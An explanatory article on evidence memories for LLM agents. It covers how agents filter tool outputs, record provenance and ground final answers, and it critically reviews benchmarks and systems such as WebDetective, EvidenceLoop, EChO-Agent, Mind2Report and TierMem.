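# Evidence memories in LLM agents: filtering tool outputs and grounding the final answer

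## What is an evidence memory for?

An evidence memory is a store that an AI agent keeps outside its running conversation. It holds tool outputs, or facts taken from them, each with its source. Designers add one because an agent that searches the web, reads files or runs code builds up a long record in which useful facts are mixed with failed requests, page menus and the agent's own plans. With an evidence memory, the agent can write its final answer from a short list of sourced facts, and a reader can trace each statement to its source.

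### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (roughly a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the predictions fit a very large body of writing, and in the process the parameters come to encode many facts. In parametric generation, the model receives only a question and answers it from those parameters alone.

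A model's parameters don't change after training, so they miss later events, and they contain little about specialised subjects. A model that lacks the relevant fact will often answer anyway. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three different expansions, all wrong.

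Kalai and colleagues' explanation is partly statistical. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns in language, so it can give the date reliably only if the date appeared in its training data. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that the rate of invented answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could correct this, but most benchmarks score "I don't know" as an error. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while abstention (declining to answer) scores zero. Search does not remove this incentive, since some questions have no findable answer and an agent that finds nothing can still guess.

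Looking things up is the natural remedy for missing knowledge. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a text generator to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. A retriever picks the handful of passages that best match the question, the system attaches each passage to the question, and the generator works out how likely an answer is given each pair. In one version of the design, the system then combines the results like this:

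p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and z runs over the retrieved passages. p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives a passage, so an answer that fits a well-matched passage gets a higher probability. Lewis and colleagues called the index the "non-parametric memory" and the generator's parameters the "parametric memory". On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, versus 36.6% for the best model without retrieval in their comparison.

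A model that is given sources can still draw on what it learned in training. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% of the Natural Questions items right. Some of those answers may have come from partial clues in the passages, but the generator could also complete the title of a Hemingway novel from its parameters alone, so it was clearly still using learned knowledge.

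In this form of retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches before the model writes, and the model uses whatever the search returns. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research agents, describes a shift from this passive retrieval to systems that plan, search, filter noisy pages and search again. Such a system is an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, called a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and sends back text, called the tool output. A deep research agent runs the loop for many steps and then produces a report with citations.

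The standard loop dates from 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between a thought (a line of free-form reasoning), an action and an observation. For factual questions they allowed three actions. The model could search for a Wikipedia article and get its first five sentences, look up a string within the article, or finish with an answer. They define the agent's context at step t as

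c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. A thought simply joins the end of the same sequence. Nothing in this definition removes anything. A search that returned nothing stays next to the search that found the key sentence, and the model writes its answer from the whole sequence. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes this kind of memory as a "flat dialogue history".

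A flat history is fine for five steps, but over fifty or more it runs into the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a guide for developers, describes tool results, reasoning and user messages accumulating until the agent reaches the limit or its operator pays for text that no longer helps. Even before the limit, a model's recall of what is in the window gets worse as the window fills. A bigger window delays reaching the limit, but Joshi (2026) points out in *Eywa*, a design for long-term agent memory, that someone or something still has to decide what to store, revise and forget.

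### An example question and its trace

Consider the question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" Cornes is a former Australian rules footballer, and an ordinary web search would settle the matter in seconds. The question comes from WebDetective, a benchmark that hides the direct statement so that an agent has to assemble the answer from three facts:

1. Kane Cornes has a brother, Chad Cornes.
2. Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes.
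3. Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes.

A stepmother's husband is normally the child's father, and brothers normally share a father, so we can infer that Kane's father is Graham Cornes.

An agent rarely collects three facts in three clean steps. The table below shows an invented trace, the full record of an agent's run. Real traces are far longer, and a single web page can fill thousands of tokens.

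| Line | What enters the history | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: find an article on Kane Cornes and look for relatives | Procedural noise (plan) |
| 2 | Search for "Kane Cornes family"; the request times out | Procedural noise (failed call) |
| 3 | Second attempt opens the article: site menu, login link, table of season statistics | Procedural noise (page clutter) |
| 4 | Same article, further down: Kane has a brother, Chad Cornes | **Evidence** |
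| 5 | A mirror site's copy of the same article, with the same sentence about Chad | Procedural noise (duplicate page) |
| 6 | Plan: open the article on Chad Cornes | Procedural noise (plan) |
| 7 | Article on Chad: his stepmother is Nicole Cornes | **Evidence** |
| 8 | Article on Nicole: her husband is Graham Cornes | **Evidence** |
| 9 | Draft answer: Graham Cornes | Inference from lines 4, 7 and 8 |

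Procedural noise is material that records how the agent worked but does not bear on the answer. It can still matter while the agent is working. The timeout in line 2 caused the second attempt, and without the plan in line 6 the agent might never have opened Chad's article. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agent runs, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. The timeout, for example, is a tool output that affected the agent's next step but gives no reason to believe that Graham is Kane's father.

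Two of the labels depend on context. The season statistics in line 3 are clutter for a question about family, but they would be evidence for a question about how many games Cornes played. The mirror copy in line 5 counts as noise only because line 4 already contains the same relevant sentence. A model reading the whole trace could mistake the copy for a second, independent source.

With the trace in view, the ways of writing an answer come apart:

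- **Parametric generation.** The model sees only the question. If training left it with the right name, it may produce that name, and otherwise it will probably guess.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation.** The model sees the question and a few passages that resemble it. For this question the retriever would probably favour passages about Kane. It could easily miss the article on Nicole, because nothing in the question points to her.
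- **The standard agent loop.** The model sees lines 1 to 8 in full, menus and timeout included.
- **Evidence-conditioned generation.** The model sees the question and a selected set of evidence records, here the contents of lines 4, 7 and 8, each with its source. An ordered set like this, which together supports an answer, is an evidence chain.

The argument for the last option is that clutter hurts the model's answers. *Demystifying deep search* uses the term "lead-astray" for runs in which a model has everything it needs and could answer from clean evidence, but fails amid irrelevant pages and failed attempts. Selecting the evidence first is meant to prevent that failure, but the selection can leave out something the answer needs. If it drops line 7, for example, the model has a brother and a married woman but no link between them.

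### Supported is not the same as true

A claim is supported if it follows from the evidence the agent holds, and true if it matches the world. The two properties usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

An answer can be supported by evidence without being true, and true without being supported. If the article on Nicole named the wrong husband, an agent that read it carefully and reasoned correctly would give a supported but false answer, with an accurate citation. If every search had timed out and the model had produced "Graham Cornes" from its parameters, the answer would be true but unsupported. An examiner with an answer key would mark it correct, but a reader who wanted to check it would have no cited source to consult.

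Yao and colleagues read through samples of their model's runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining Wikipedia articles, and found correct answers with unsupported reasoning or facts behind them. A score based only on final answers would have missed these cases. Among the sampled runs that ended in the right answer, 6% of those with tools and 14% of those without contained invented reasoning or facts.

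Researchers use different terms for the same split. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses "factuality" errors for conflicts with verifiable facts about the world, and "faithfulness" errors for failures that involve the supplied text or the instructions. Joshi states the limit of any evidence store: "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." Provenance is the recorded path from a claim back to the tool output it came from. Joshi's system stores conversations, so if a user says something false, the system can record who said it and confirm that the stored fact matches the words, but it cannot check whether the words were true.

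In this literature, "verified" usually means that a person or a program judged that the stored text supports a claim, and seldom that anyone checked whether the claim is true.

Deciding whether evidence supports an answer takes some judgement. In the Cornes example, the three facts do not prove that Graham Cornes is Kane's father, although he is. Chad and Kane could be half-brothers with different fathers, or Nicole could have divorced their father and married someone else. A strict checker could reasonably reject the answer as unsupported, while a lenient one would accept it based on ordinary assumptions about families. Two systems that both report "supported" claims may therefore be applying quite different standards.

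### Two comparisons to keep apart

People who argue that an evidence memory makes agents more reliable are often making one of two comparisons, and evidence for one does not support the other.

One comparison tests whether a model that can look things up makes fewer unsupported claims than the same model working from its parameters. In an early version, Yao and colleagues gave one model the same kinds of question with and without access to Wikipedia, then classified a sample of the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But empty or unhelpful searches made up 23% of the failures with tools, and reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated earlier steps, rose from 16% to 47% of failures. With tools, overall accuracy fell from 29.4% to 27.4% on HotpotQA but rose from 56.3% to 60.9% on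 FEVER, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.

None of this says anything about evidence memories, because the agent with tools didn't have one. It answered from the flat history.

**Evidence memory versus tools alone.** In this comparison, both agents can search. A fair test would hold the model, tools and computing budget fixed, and vary only whether the model sees the whole trace or the selected records when it writes the answer. This is hard to arrange because selecting records takes extra model calls, and a system with an evidence memory may also include a checking step or additional searches. Any of these could account for a gain.

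Comparing a complete evidence-memory system with a bare model doesn't isolate the effect of the memory, because the system also has a search tool. On the Cornes question, a bare model might guess wrong while an agent with an evidence memory answers correctly. If an ordinary agent with the same search tool also answers correctly, the improvement came from the search, and the memory added nothing to accuracy, though it may have made the answer easier to check.

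## What does an evidence memory store, and how does an agent use it?

*Demystifying deep search* (October 2025, then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) introduced EvidenceLoop, an agent design that relies on an evidence memory, and WebDetective, the benchmark that contains the Kane Cornes question. The researchers compared EvidenceLoop with an ordinary agent that had the same underlying model and search tool. The results are therefore relevant to what a memory adds to search, although EvidenceLoop also adds several other things.

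### EvidenceLoop step by step

In each round of EvidenceLoop, several copies of the model, called solvers, search in parallel, each with a limited number of actions. On the Cornes question, one solver might look into football clubs while another looks into relatives.

Whenever a solver runs a search or opens a page, the system saves the complete result in the evidence memory under a unique evidence ID and returns both the full text and the ID to the solver. The text is still unfiltered, so the solver reads the whole page, including its menus and statistics. For the rest of the round, the solver works from a growing history, much as an ordinary agent does.

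Between rounds, an extraction agent (another language model call with its own instructions) reads what all the solvers did and picks out the findings, their evidence IDs and any directions worth following. An aggregation agent then merges these into one short summary, and every solver starts the next round from that summary.

After one or two rounds on the Cornes question, the memory might look like this. The IDs and summary lines in the first two rows come from the paper's example, and the rest is invented to complete the chain.

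| Evidence ID | What the memory stores in full | Line in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| EID-042 | Article on Kane Cornes, including the site menu and season statistics | Kane has brother Chad |
| EID-089 | Article on Chad Cornes | Chad's stepmother is Nicole |
| EID-113 | Article on Nicole Cornes | Nicole's husband is Graham |

A solver in the next round gets the summary lines and the IDs, but not the articles. If it needs more detail, perhaps to see whether Kane and Chad have the same mother, it can call a retrieve action with the ID to get the original text. A bad summary therefore does less damage than it would if the original were gone. But if a summary leaves out an important detail with no sign that anything is missing, the solver has no reason to retrieve the original.

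When a solver has an answer, it must split it into atomic claims and attach an evidence ID to each. For "Graham Cornes", the claims would be the three summary lines in the table. A verification agent then fetches the stored text and checks three things:

1. Does each source support the claim attached to it?
2. Do the claims together lead to the answer?
3. Does the answer address the question?

The Cornes answer should pass the first check easily. The second check depends on whether the verifier accepts ordinary assumptions about families. If the verifier accepts the answer, the search stops. Otherwise, it sends back specific feedback, and the solver can use its remaining actions to fill the gap.

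If the rounds run out before any answer passes verification, a final aggregation agent gathers all the evidence, and a solver with no search tool tries to answer from that alone. This fallback is the closest EvidenceLoop comes to generating an answer purely from stored evidence. Normally, a solver proposes its answer with its latest searches still in its context, including irrelevant results, and only the verifier has to work from the stored evidence.

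### How WebDetective separates finding from using

An agent that answers wrongly may have missed a fact, or it may have found every fact and failed to put them together. A single accuracy score doesn't show which happened. Many benchmarks also make the search artificially easy by putting hints in the question. Some questions spell out the route to the answer, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" Others list attributes of the answer, such as being a former footballer who presents on a particular radio station. WebDetective's questions leave out both kinds of hint, as in the question of who Kane Cornes's father is.

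The researchers built the questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles in which one article answers a question about the other. They removed the direct link between the two, found the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia's hyperlinks, and extracted the linking sentence from each page on the route. A question passed only if a language model failed it without evidence, answered it correctly with all the extracted sentences, and failed it again when any one of them was missing. Two annotators reviewed about 450 questions that passed and kept 200, most of which need two or three steps.

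Agents search a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides each name in the chain until the agent has visited the page before it. On the Cornes question, an agent can't discover Nicole without first opening Chad's article. The sandbox also logs every visit, so the benchmark can score the stages separately:

- **Knowledge sufficiency** is the share of questions for which the agent had everything it needed. A fact counts if the agent visited the right page, or if the model can complete a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___" from its parameters. An agent that took a different route also qualifies if a judge model can answer from the pages it visited.
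- **Knowledge utilisation** measures how well the agent turns sufficient knowledge into correct answers.
- **Good refusal** measures how well the agent abstains when, and only when, it lacks the knowledge.

The last two are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. For knowledge utilisation, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (s + a)

where s is the number of questions with sufficient knowledge, a is the number the agent attempts, and c is the number it answers correctly with sufficient knowledge. An agent loses points both for wasting evidence that it has and for attempting questions without enough of it. Good refusal has the same form, with justified refusals in place of c, insufficient-knowledge questions in place of s, and all refusals in place of a.

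Knowledge sufficiency is a looser standard than support, as used earlier, because facts stored only in the model's parameters also count. A model could therefore score well on knowledge sufficiency with an incomplete set of evidence records.

The researchers ran 25 models as ordinary agents, with at most 40 tool calls and a context window of 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's o3-Pro did best, with 56.0% correct. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, and its good-refusal score was 8.89%, so it rarely abstained when it should have. Today's models are much stronger than these 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the distinction between finding evidence and using it is still useful.

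### Forget and Lead-astray

WebDetective retests a model on questions it got wrong despite having sufficient knowledge. The model gets each question again with only the relevant evidence from the pages it visited, without the searches, menus and dead ends.

The benchmark classifies the original failure as **Lead-astray** if the model now answers correctly, and as **Forget** if it still fails. Suppose an agent reads the articles on Kane and Chad but never opens Nicole's. The model can name Nicole's husband when asked directly, but doesn't use that fact when given the clean evidence and asked for Kane's father. That would be a Forget failure, and so would a failure to combine three facts that are all in the evidence.

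Filtering alone can't fix a Forget failure, because the test has already removed the irrelevant material. *Demystifying deep search* reports that the Forget rate exceeded the Lead-astray rate by an average of 10.35 percentage points across the models, and concludes that the main bottleneck is combining evidence rather than resisting distraction.

That average depends heavily on a few models. GPT-OSS-120B had a Forget rate of 100% and a Lead-astray rate of 0%, but had sufficient knowledge for only 32 questions to begin with. The median gap among the 25 models is about 4 points. Without the four models with the largest gaps, the mean falls below 1 point.

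The pattern also differs for the five models with the most correct answers. None had a higher Forget rate than Lead-astray rate, and GPT-5 had a Forget rate of 18% and a Lead-astray rate of 33%. Clutter was at least as big a problem for these models as failing to use clean evidence, so better evidence selection could help them more than the overall average suggests. Their Forget rates still ranged from 18% to 27%, and no filter would fix those failures.

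Lead-astray rates probably overstate what a real filter could achieve, because a working agent has to guess which sentences belong to the answer's chain, while the benchmark identifies them in advance. The clean test is also a second attempt at the question, and some of these attempts may have succeeded by luck because the models' outputs are somewhat random.

### What changed with EvidenceLoop

For the main comparison, the researchers ran EvidenceLoop on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with three solvers per round and up to three rounds.

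| Measure | Ordinary agent | EvidenceLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Knowledge sufficiency | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Knowledge-utilisation F1 | 15.55% | 23.79% |
| Good-refusal F1 | 18.81% | 17.98% |
| Lead-astray | 51.2% | 41.5% |
| Forget | 37.4% | 41.5% |

EvidenceLoop had sufficient knowledge no more often than the ordinary agent, but used it better. Lead-astray fell, as we would expect if summaries protect a model from clutter.

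Some of those rescued questions may have failed in another way. The paper formally defines the Forget and Lead-astray percentages as shares of failures only, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions out of the 123 with sufficient knowledge. If 123 is the denominator, Lead-astray fell from 63 questions to 51 while Forget rose from 46 to 51, so their total fell by only seven, from 109 to 102.

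Good refusal did not improve, even though the agent is designed to refuse when verification shows that the evidence is incomplete. The fallback stage may be partly responsible, since it prompts the agent for an answer when no earlier answer has passed.

The F1 formula also gives a rough idea of how many correct answers the agent gave without sufficient knowledge. For the ordinary agent, s is 123 and a can't exceed 200, so a score of 15.55% means c was at most 25. The agent answered 40 questions correctly, so at least 15 of its correct answers came on questions where the benchmark did not credit it with the full set of facts. For some of these, it probably relied reasonably on remembered knowledge, and others may have been guesses.

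The gain in accuracy of five percentage points, or ten questions, is small for a test of this size. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of ±6.9 points for a score near 50%, and the same calculation gives roughly ±6 points for scores this low. Chance is a less likely explanation because accuracy also rose with other base models, from 20.5% to 28.5% with a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 19.0% to 23.5% with Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. With GLM-4.5-Air, however, knowledge utilisation rose only slightly, from 17.97% to 19.70%.

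A bigger problem is the difference in computation, since EvidenceLoop can use up to nine solver runs on a question, plus extraction, aggregation and verification, while the ordinary agent gets one run. In a separate scaling test, increasing the solvers per round from one to three raised EvidenceLoop's accuracy from 49% to 56%. The memory design stayed the same, so the gain came from extra searching. The scores in that test are about twice those in the main comparison, so the set-up must have differed.

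The most informative evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. The researchers ran it with the later version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Version | Search Score | Knowledge-utilisation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 65.5% | 16.36% |
| Full EvidenceLoop | 71.5% | 25.00% |
| EvidenceLoop without memory | 63.0% | 24.38% |
| EvidenceLoop without verification | 68.6% | 23.46% |

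The Search Score is knowledge sufficiency plus credit for correct answers reached by an efficient shortcut. Removing EvidenceLoop's memory cut this score by 8.5 points, but over 90% of the system's improvement in knowledge utilisation remained. Most of that improvement also remained without verification, so the parallel rounds and the merging between them may account for much of it.

In this experiment, the memory helped the agent more with searching than with writing the answer. In the paper's failure cases, ordinary agents often used some of their limited actions to search again for people they had already found or to reopen pages they had already read. A list of findings with IDs would help prevent this, which may explain the result.

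The paper does not report accuracy for the reduced versions in the ablation or explain what the verifier uses once the stored sources are gone.

None of these experiments tests the retrieve action on its own. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a study of agents that save lessons from past tasks. In its system, WikiTrace, each lesson links to a full record of the run that produced it. Across eight sets of tasks, agents with the links scored 90.2 on average, against 87.0 for agents with the same lessons but no links. Lessons can also make an agent fail at tasks it could already do. This happened on 4.5% of such tasks with the links and 6.5% without them.

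Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the source records, but their agents also received instructions on when to check a lesson. Runs in which the agent never opened a source also did better than the comparison runs, so reading the sources can't fully explain the difference. WikiTrace also stores advice rather than facts for an answer. It offers modest support for keeping source records available, in a setting rather different from EvidenceLoop's.

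### What belongs in an evidence record

EvidenceLoop records little about each piece of evidence. The paper describes the memory in one place as full documents with IDs, and in another as entries that each hold an entity, a snippet and a source. Either format is enough for an agent that discards its evidence after answering one question. An agent that keeps its evidence for weeks needs more information, such as when it fetched a page and whether anything has since replaced it.

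Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent records, list what a system should save when it writes to memory. Here is their list applied to the fact about Chad's stepmother, with an identifier added and invented values:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EID-089 |
| Source type | Web page, from the tool that opens articles |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:05 |
| Author of the record | Extraction agent |
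| Supporting evidence | The sentence in Chad's article that names his stepmother, with a link to the full text |
| Transformation | Extracted from the page and shortened |
| Confidence | High |
| Update history | No revisions |

Wang and colleagues want the transformation field to distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised entries. "Chad's stepmother is Nicole" is an extracted fact, because a page states it. "Kane's father is Graham" is an inference from three pages. If the agent saved the inference without a label, it might later treat it as stated by a source and miss that it depends on the assumption about half-brothers.

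Some systems also record why a piece of evidence matters. QEMem, the system in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), turns retrieved material into structured "ViewCards". Each card records its role in answering the current question, for example as a possible answer, an intermediate fact or a constraint on dates. The record about Chad would be an intermediate fact for the Cornes question, but it would contain the answer to "Who is Chad Cornes's stepmother?" Because a record's role depends on the question, the system has to work it out again for each new question.

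When the agent retrieves a record, the system should log the query that retrieved it and the claims or actions that then relied on it. When new information leads to an update, the system should keep the old version and the reason for the change.

In Wang and colleagues' definition, new evidence invalidates an item if it is later than the item, at least as authoritative, and either contradicts the item or removes a condition the item depends on. The invalidated item stays in the store, but the agent may no longer use it to support anything. Suppose the article on Nicole had named the wrong husband and an editor corrected it a week later. Without the old record, nobody could explain why the agent had given the wrong answer. Marking the record as invalid instead of deleting it preserves the explanation and, if the system logged which claims used the record, shows which answers need rechecking.

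Existing memory systems are better at tracking what they write and retrieve than at the later steps of handling conflicts and verifying memories against evidence. All the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed at least partially supported tracking, but none fully supported either of the later steps.

### A list of records or a graph of claims

The simplest evidence memory is a flat store, a list of records that each have an ID. It can record what a page contained, and the agent can cite its entries in an answer, but it doesn't record how one claim depends on another or that two sources disagree.

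A claim-evidence graph stores those relationships too. Its nodes are claims and pieces of evidence, and its links have labels such as "supports" or "contradicts". In the Cornes case, each of the three articles would support one claim, and the three claims would together support the answer.

The agent in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) keeps its evidence in a structured file outside the model's context. Each fact links to the paper it came from and has a label for whether it supports, refutes or is neutral towards the scientific claim in question. The agent reads and changes the file by writing short programs, so the stored facts don't get paraphrased repeatedly during the run. Opposing findings also stay visible because they have their own label.

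Labelled links let a system separate two relationships that a citation tends to blur. Wang and colleagues use "derive" for content that comes from a source and "support" for content that the source justifies. If the extraction agent misread Chad's article and wrote "Chad's mother is Nicole", the claim would derive from the article, but the article wouldn't support it. A flat store would show the claim with a real source attached, and a reader would have to open the article to notice the mistake.

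They also separate an agent's citation from a checker's judgement. In EvidenceLoop, the solver attaches EID-089 to a claim, and the verifier then decides whether EID-089 supports it. A system that stores both can find citations that do not support their claims and supporting sources that the agent failed to cite.

The graph is most useful when a record turns out to be wrong. If EID-089 is false, a search through a flat store finds the sentences that cite it, but would miss the conclusion that Graham is Kane's father, which may cite only the article on Nicole. A graph would link the faulty record to the claim about Chad's stepmother, and that claim to the conclusion.

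This extra structure takes a lot of work to get right. Software can automatically log that the agent opened a page or passed it to the model, but a model or a person has to judge whether the page supports a claim. They have to do this for each link, by a fixed standard, and each judgement can be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the risk, and say links between claims and sources are often enough for low-risk questions. For a three-fact answer like this one, a list of records with IDs would probably do. A graph is easier to justify for a long report whose conclusions build on one another, or for evidence that is likely to change after the agent has used it.

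## How are tool outputs filtered, and what must not be thrown away?

A filter only selects from what is already in the trace, so a perfect reader would do at least as well with the whole trace as with the selection. Filtering helps only because clutter makes language models worse readers, and a filter can also remove something the answer needs.

### Why less text can give better answers

Information theorists call this limit the data-processing inequality. For a given kind of question, let A be the correct answer, T the trace, and E the evidence that a filter extracts from T. If the filter works from the trace alone, then

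I(A; E) ≤ I(A; T)

Here I(A; T) is the mutual information between A and T, the amount by which seeing T reduces uncertainty about A. The two sides are equal only when the discarded material carried no further information about the answer. On the Cornes question, a filter that drops the timeout, the menus and the duplicate page loses no information about the answer.

The value of filtering depends on the model, and it should shrink as models get better at reading long contexts. Suppose a perfect reader could answer 90 of 100 questions from the full traces, while the real model answers only 60. A filter removes most of the clutter, but in five cases it also removes a fact needed for the answer. A perfect reader could now answer only 85, but the real model might answer 75 because it misreads much less. A better model that already answered 88 from the full traces could only do worse with the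 same filter.

In most designs the filter is a language model, so a model still has to read the full tool output. But the filter's task is easier than the agent's, because it can read one page at a time and doesn't have to plan the next search or write an answer.

Using a model as the filter also makes it harder to ensure that the filter works from the trace alone. An extraction agent may fill in the name of Kane Cornes's father from its training data, even if the name never appears in the trace. Accuracy would go up, but the record would cite a page that doesn't support the name. A higher score after filtering could therefore come from less clutter or from information the second model added, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

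### Distilling tool reports into an evidence chain

Zhang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *EChO-Agent*, tried this kind of filtering on multiple-choice questions about audio clips. Their agent has four stages:

1. **Tools.** The type of question determines which tools run on the clip. One detects sound events, one transcribes speech, one estimates the speaker's emotion, and one measures musical features such as tempo and key.
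2. **Evidence.** A text model, DeepSeek-V3, turns the tools' reports into a short evidence chain.
3. **Reasoning.** An audio model, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, receives the original clip, the question, the answer options and the chain. It answers twice, with different settings and the evidence in a different order.
4. **Verification.** A text model repairs badly formatted output, looks for contradictions between the evidence and the answer, and chooses between the two answers if they differ.

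The evidence stage filters tool outputs for relevance, merges them and puts them in order. In an invented example, the question is what made a speaker stop mid-sentence. The sound detector reports speech, breaking glass at seven seconds and, with low confidence, a dog barking. The transcript breaks off at seven seconds, and the emotion tool reports surprise. Relevance filtering would drop the barking. Merging would combine the detector's and the transcript's reports of speech into one statement. Where tools conflict, the model favours the more confident or more specific report. Ordering would then put the facts in the order the answer will use them: the speaker is talking, glass breaks, the speech stops, and the speaker sounds surprised.

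Zhang and colleagues tested what each part contributed by removing the parts one at a time and running the system on MMAR, a benchmark of 1,000 audio questions. The rubric score measures how well the written reasoning meets criteria set for each question.

| Version | Accuracy | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.0% | 63.0 |
| No tools | 69.2% | 60.2 |
| Tools, but no evidence integration | 65.4% | 56.9 |
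| No verification | 69.1% | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct alone | 68.7% | 58.7 |

With unfiltered tool reports, the audio model answered 33 fewer questions correctly than the same model with no tools or pipeline, even though it could still listen to the clip. With distilled reports, the system answered 56 more correctly than with unfiltered ones. Most of that improvement came from undoing the harm of the unfiltered reports, and the gain over the plain model was only 23 questions.

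The paper doesn't report how many questions one system got right and the other got wrong, so it's unclear whether a gain of 23 questions out of 1,000 is more than noise. Only those questions help to show which system is better. A net gain of 23 passes the usual 95% test only if there were fewer than about 140 of them, and two versions of a model that are each right about 70% of the time could easily disagree more often than that. The gap of 56 questions between distilled and raw reports is more reliable, since it would pass the test at any possible number of disagreements.

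The paper also describes the gains as largest on clips that mix speech, music and other sounds. Its scores by category seem inconsistent with this, since they imply a gain of 5 questions out of 335 on mixed clips and 18 out of 665 on the rest. One of the mixed categories has only 11 questions, so a single extra correct answer raised its score by nine points.

The small overall gain seems to depend on having both the distilled evidence and verification. The version without tools still had two attempts and a verifier but beat the plain model by just half a point, so sampling two answers can't explain much of the improvement by itself. The evidence also did little by itself, since the system without verification was only 0.4 points (four questions) ahead of the plain model.

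The second model is harder to rule out as an explanation. DeepSeek-V3 handled the question and the answer options while distilling the reports, so it could have done some of the reasoning and passed the result along as "evidence". Having Qwen distill its own tool reports would help separate the two effects.

Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure how many claims are unsupported, because a model can choose the right option for a bad reason, or the wrong one after describing the clip correctly. The rubric score, which fell by 6.1 points without evidence integration, is a closer measure, but it covers the reasoning as a whole and doesn't show which statements lacked support.

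The merging step can also discard evidence that the tools disagreed. If the emotion tool reports anger and the transcript reads like a joke, the chain may contain only the interpretation that the distilling model selected. The audio model still has access to the clip, but a person who reads the chain wouldn't know about the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues list conflicts between tools as a problem for future work.

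### Gates for admitting evidence

EChO-Agent filters once, after the tools have finished. Mind2Report, a deep research agent that writes business reports, uses the filter to decide whether to keep searching. As Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Report*, describe it, the agent first drafts an outline and then sends search agents to find material for each section. Candidate evidence has to pass up to three yes-or-no checks, which they call gates:

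- **Integrity:** do the sources support the facts?
- **Freshness:** is the evidence recent enough for this topic?
- **Plurality:** does it cover as many examples or perspectives as the section needs?

In a section that compares the current market shares of three scooter makers, a three-year-old figure would fail the freshness gate, and good figures for only two makers would fail the plurality gate. When the evidence fails a gate, the agent writes new queries to fill the gap and continues until everything passes or it reaches its search limit. Each record that enters the memory contains a short statement, its source and the section it belongs to. The writer later drafts each section from those records, not from the whole search history.

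Unlike an ordinary relevance filter, the plurality gate evaluates the evidence as a set. A relevance filter could keep every record about the two scooter makers without detecting that records about the third were missing.

Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 business tasks and report that Mind2Report beat leading research agents on it. The comparison covers the whole agent, including its planning and writing, so it doesn't show how much the gates contributed.

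The gates also cause a problem when the agent finds nothing newer than the three-year-old figure. Only evidence that passes enters the memory, and the record format has no field for noting that the agent found an old figure and rejected it. The writer might then omit the topic or fill the gap from the model's parameters, when it would be most useful to tell the reader that the latest available figure is three years old. A memory could avoid this by keeping rejected evidence in a separate list, along with the gate each item failed.

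### Summaries written before the question

Relevance depends on the question, but some agents have to filter before they know what the question will be. An assistant that talks to someone for months can't keep every conversation in its context window, so it writes summaries as it goes. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a summary that reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". The summary is accurate, but it doesn't help when the person later asks whether a snack is safe.

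A better summariser can reduce this loss but not eliminate it. If a conversation contains 100 independent yes-or-no facts, a 60-bit summary can't preserve them all, so at least one possible question will have no reliable answer. If the question is known before filtering, the filter only has to keep the facts relevant to it.

TierMem, a system by Zhu and colleagues, keeps both the complete log, stored in unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens, and short summaries that link to the pages they summarize. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant summaries, and a small model called a router checks whether they contain enough to answer. If they do, the system answers from them; otherwise it opens the linked pages and then, if necessary, searches the rest of the log for a limited number of steps.

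To train the router, Zhu and colleagues answered the same questions from summaries and from the raw log. They labeled a question "escalate" when the summary answer was wrong or vague and using the raw log fixed it. A second training stage rewarded correct answers and penalized opening the log, with an extra penalty when opening it was unnecessary.

They tested the system on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversation histories. The token counts below are averages per question and include the text that the router reads.

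| What the system reads | LoCoMo accuracy | LoCoMo input tokens | LongMemEval accuracy | LongMemEval input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
| Summaries, then the log if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
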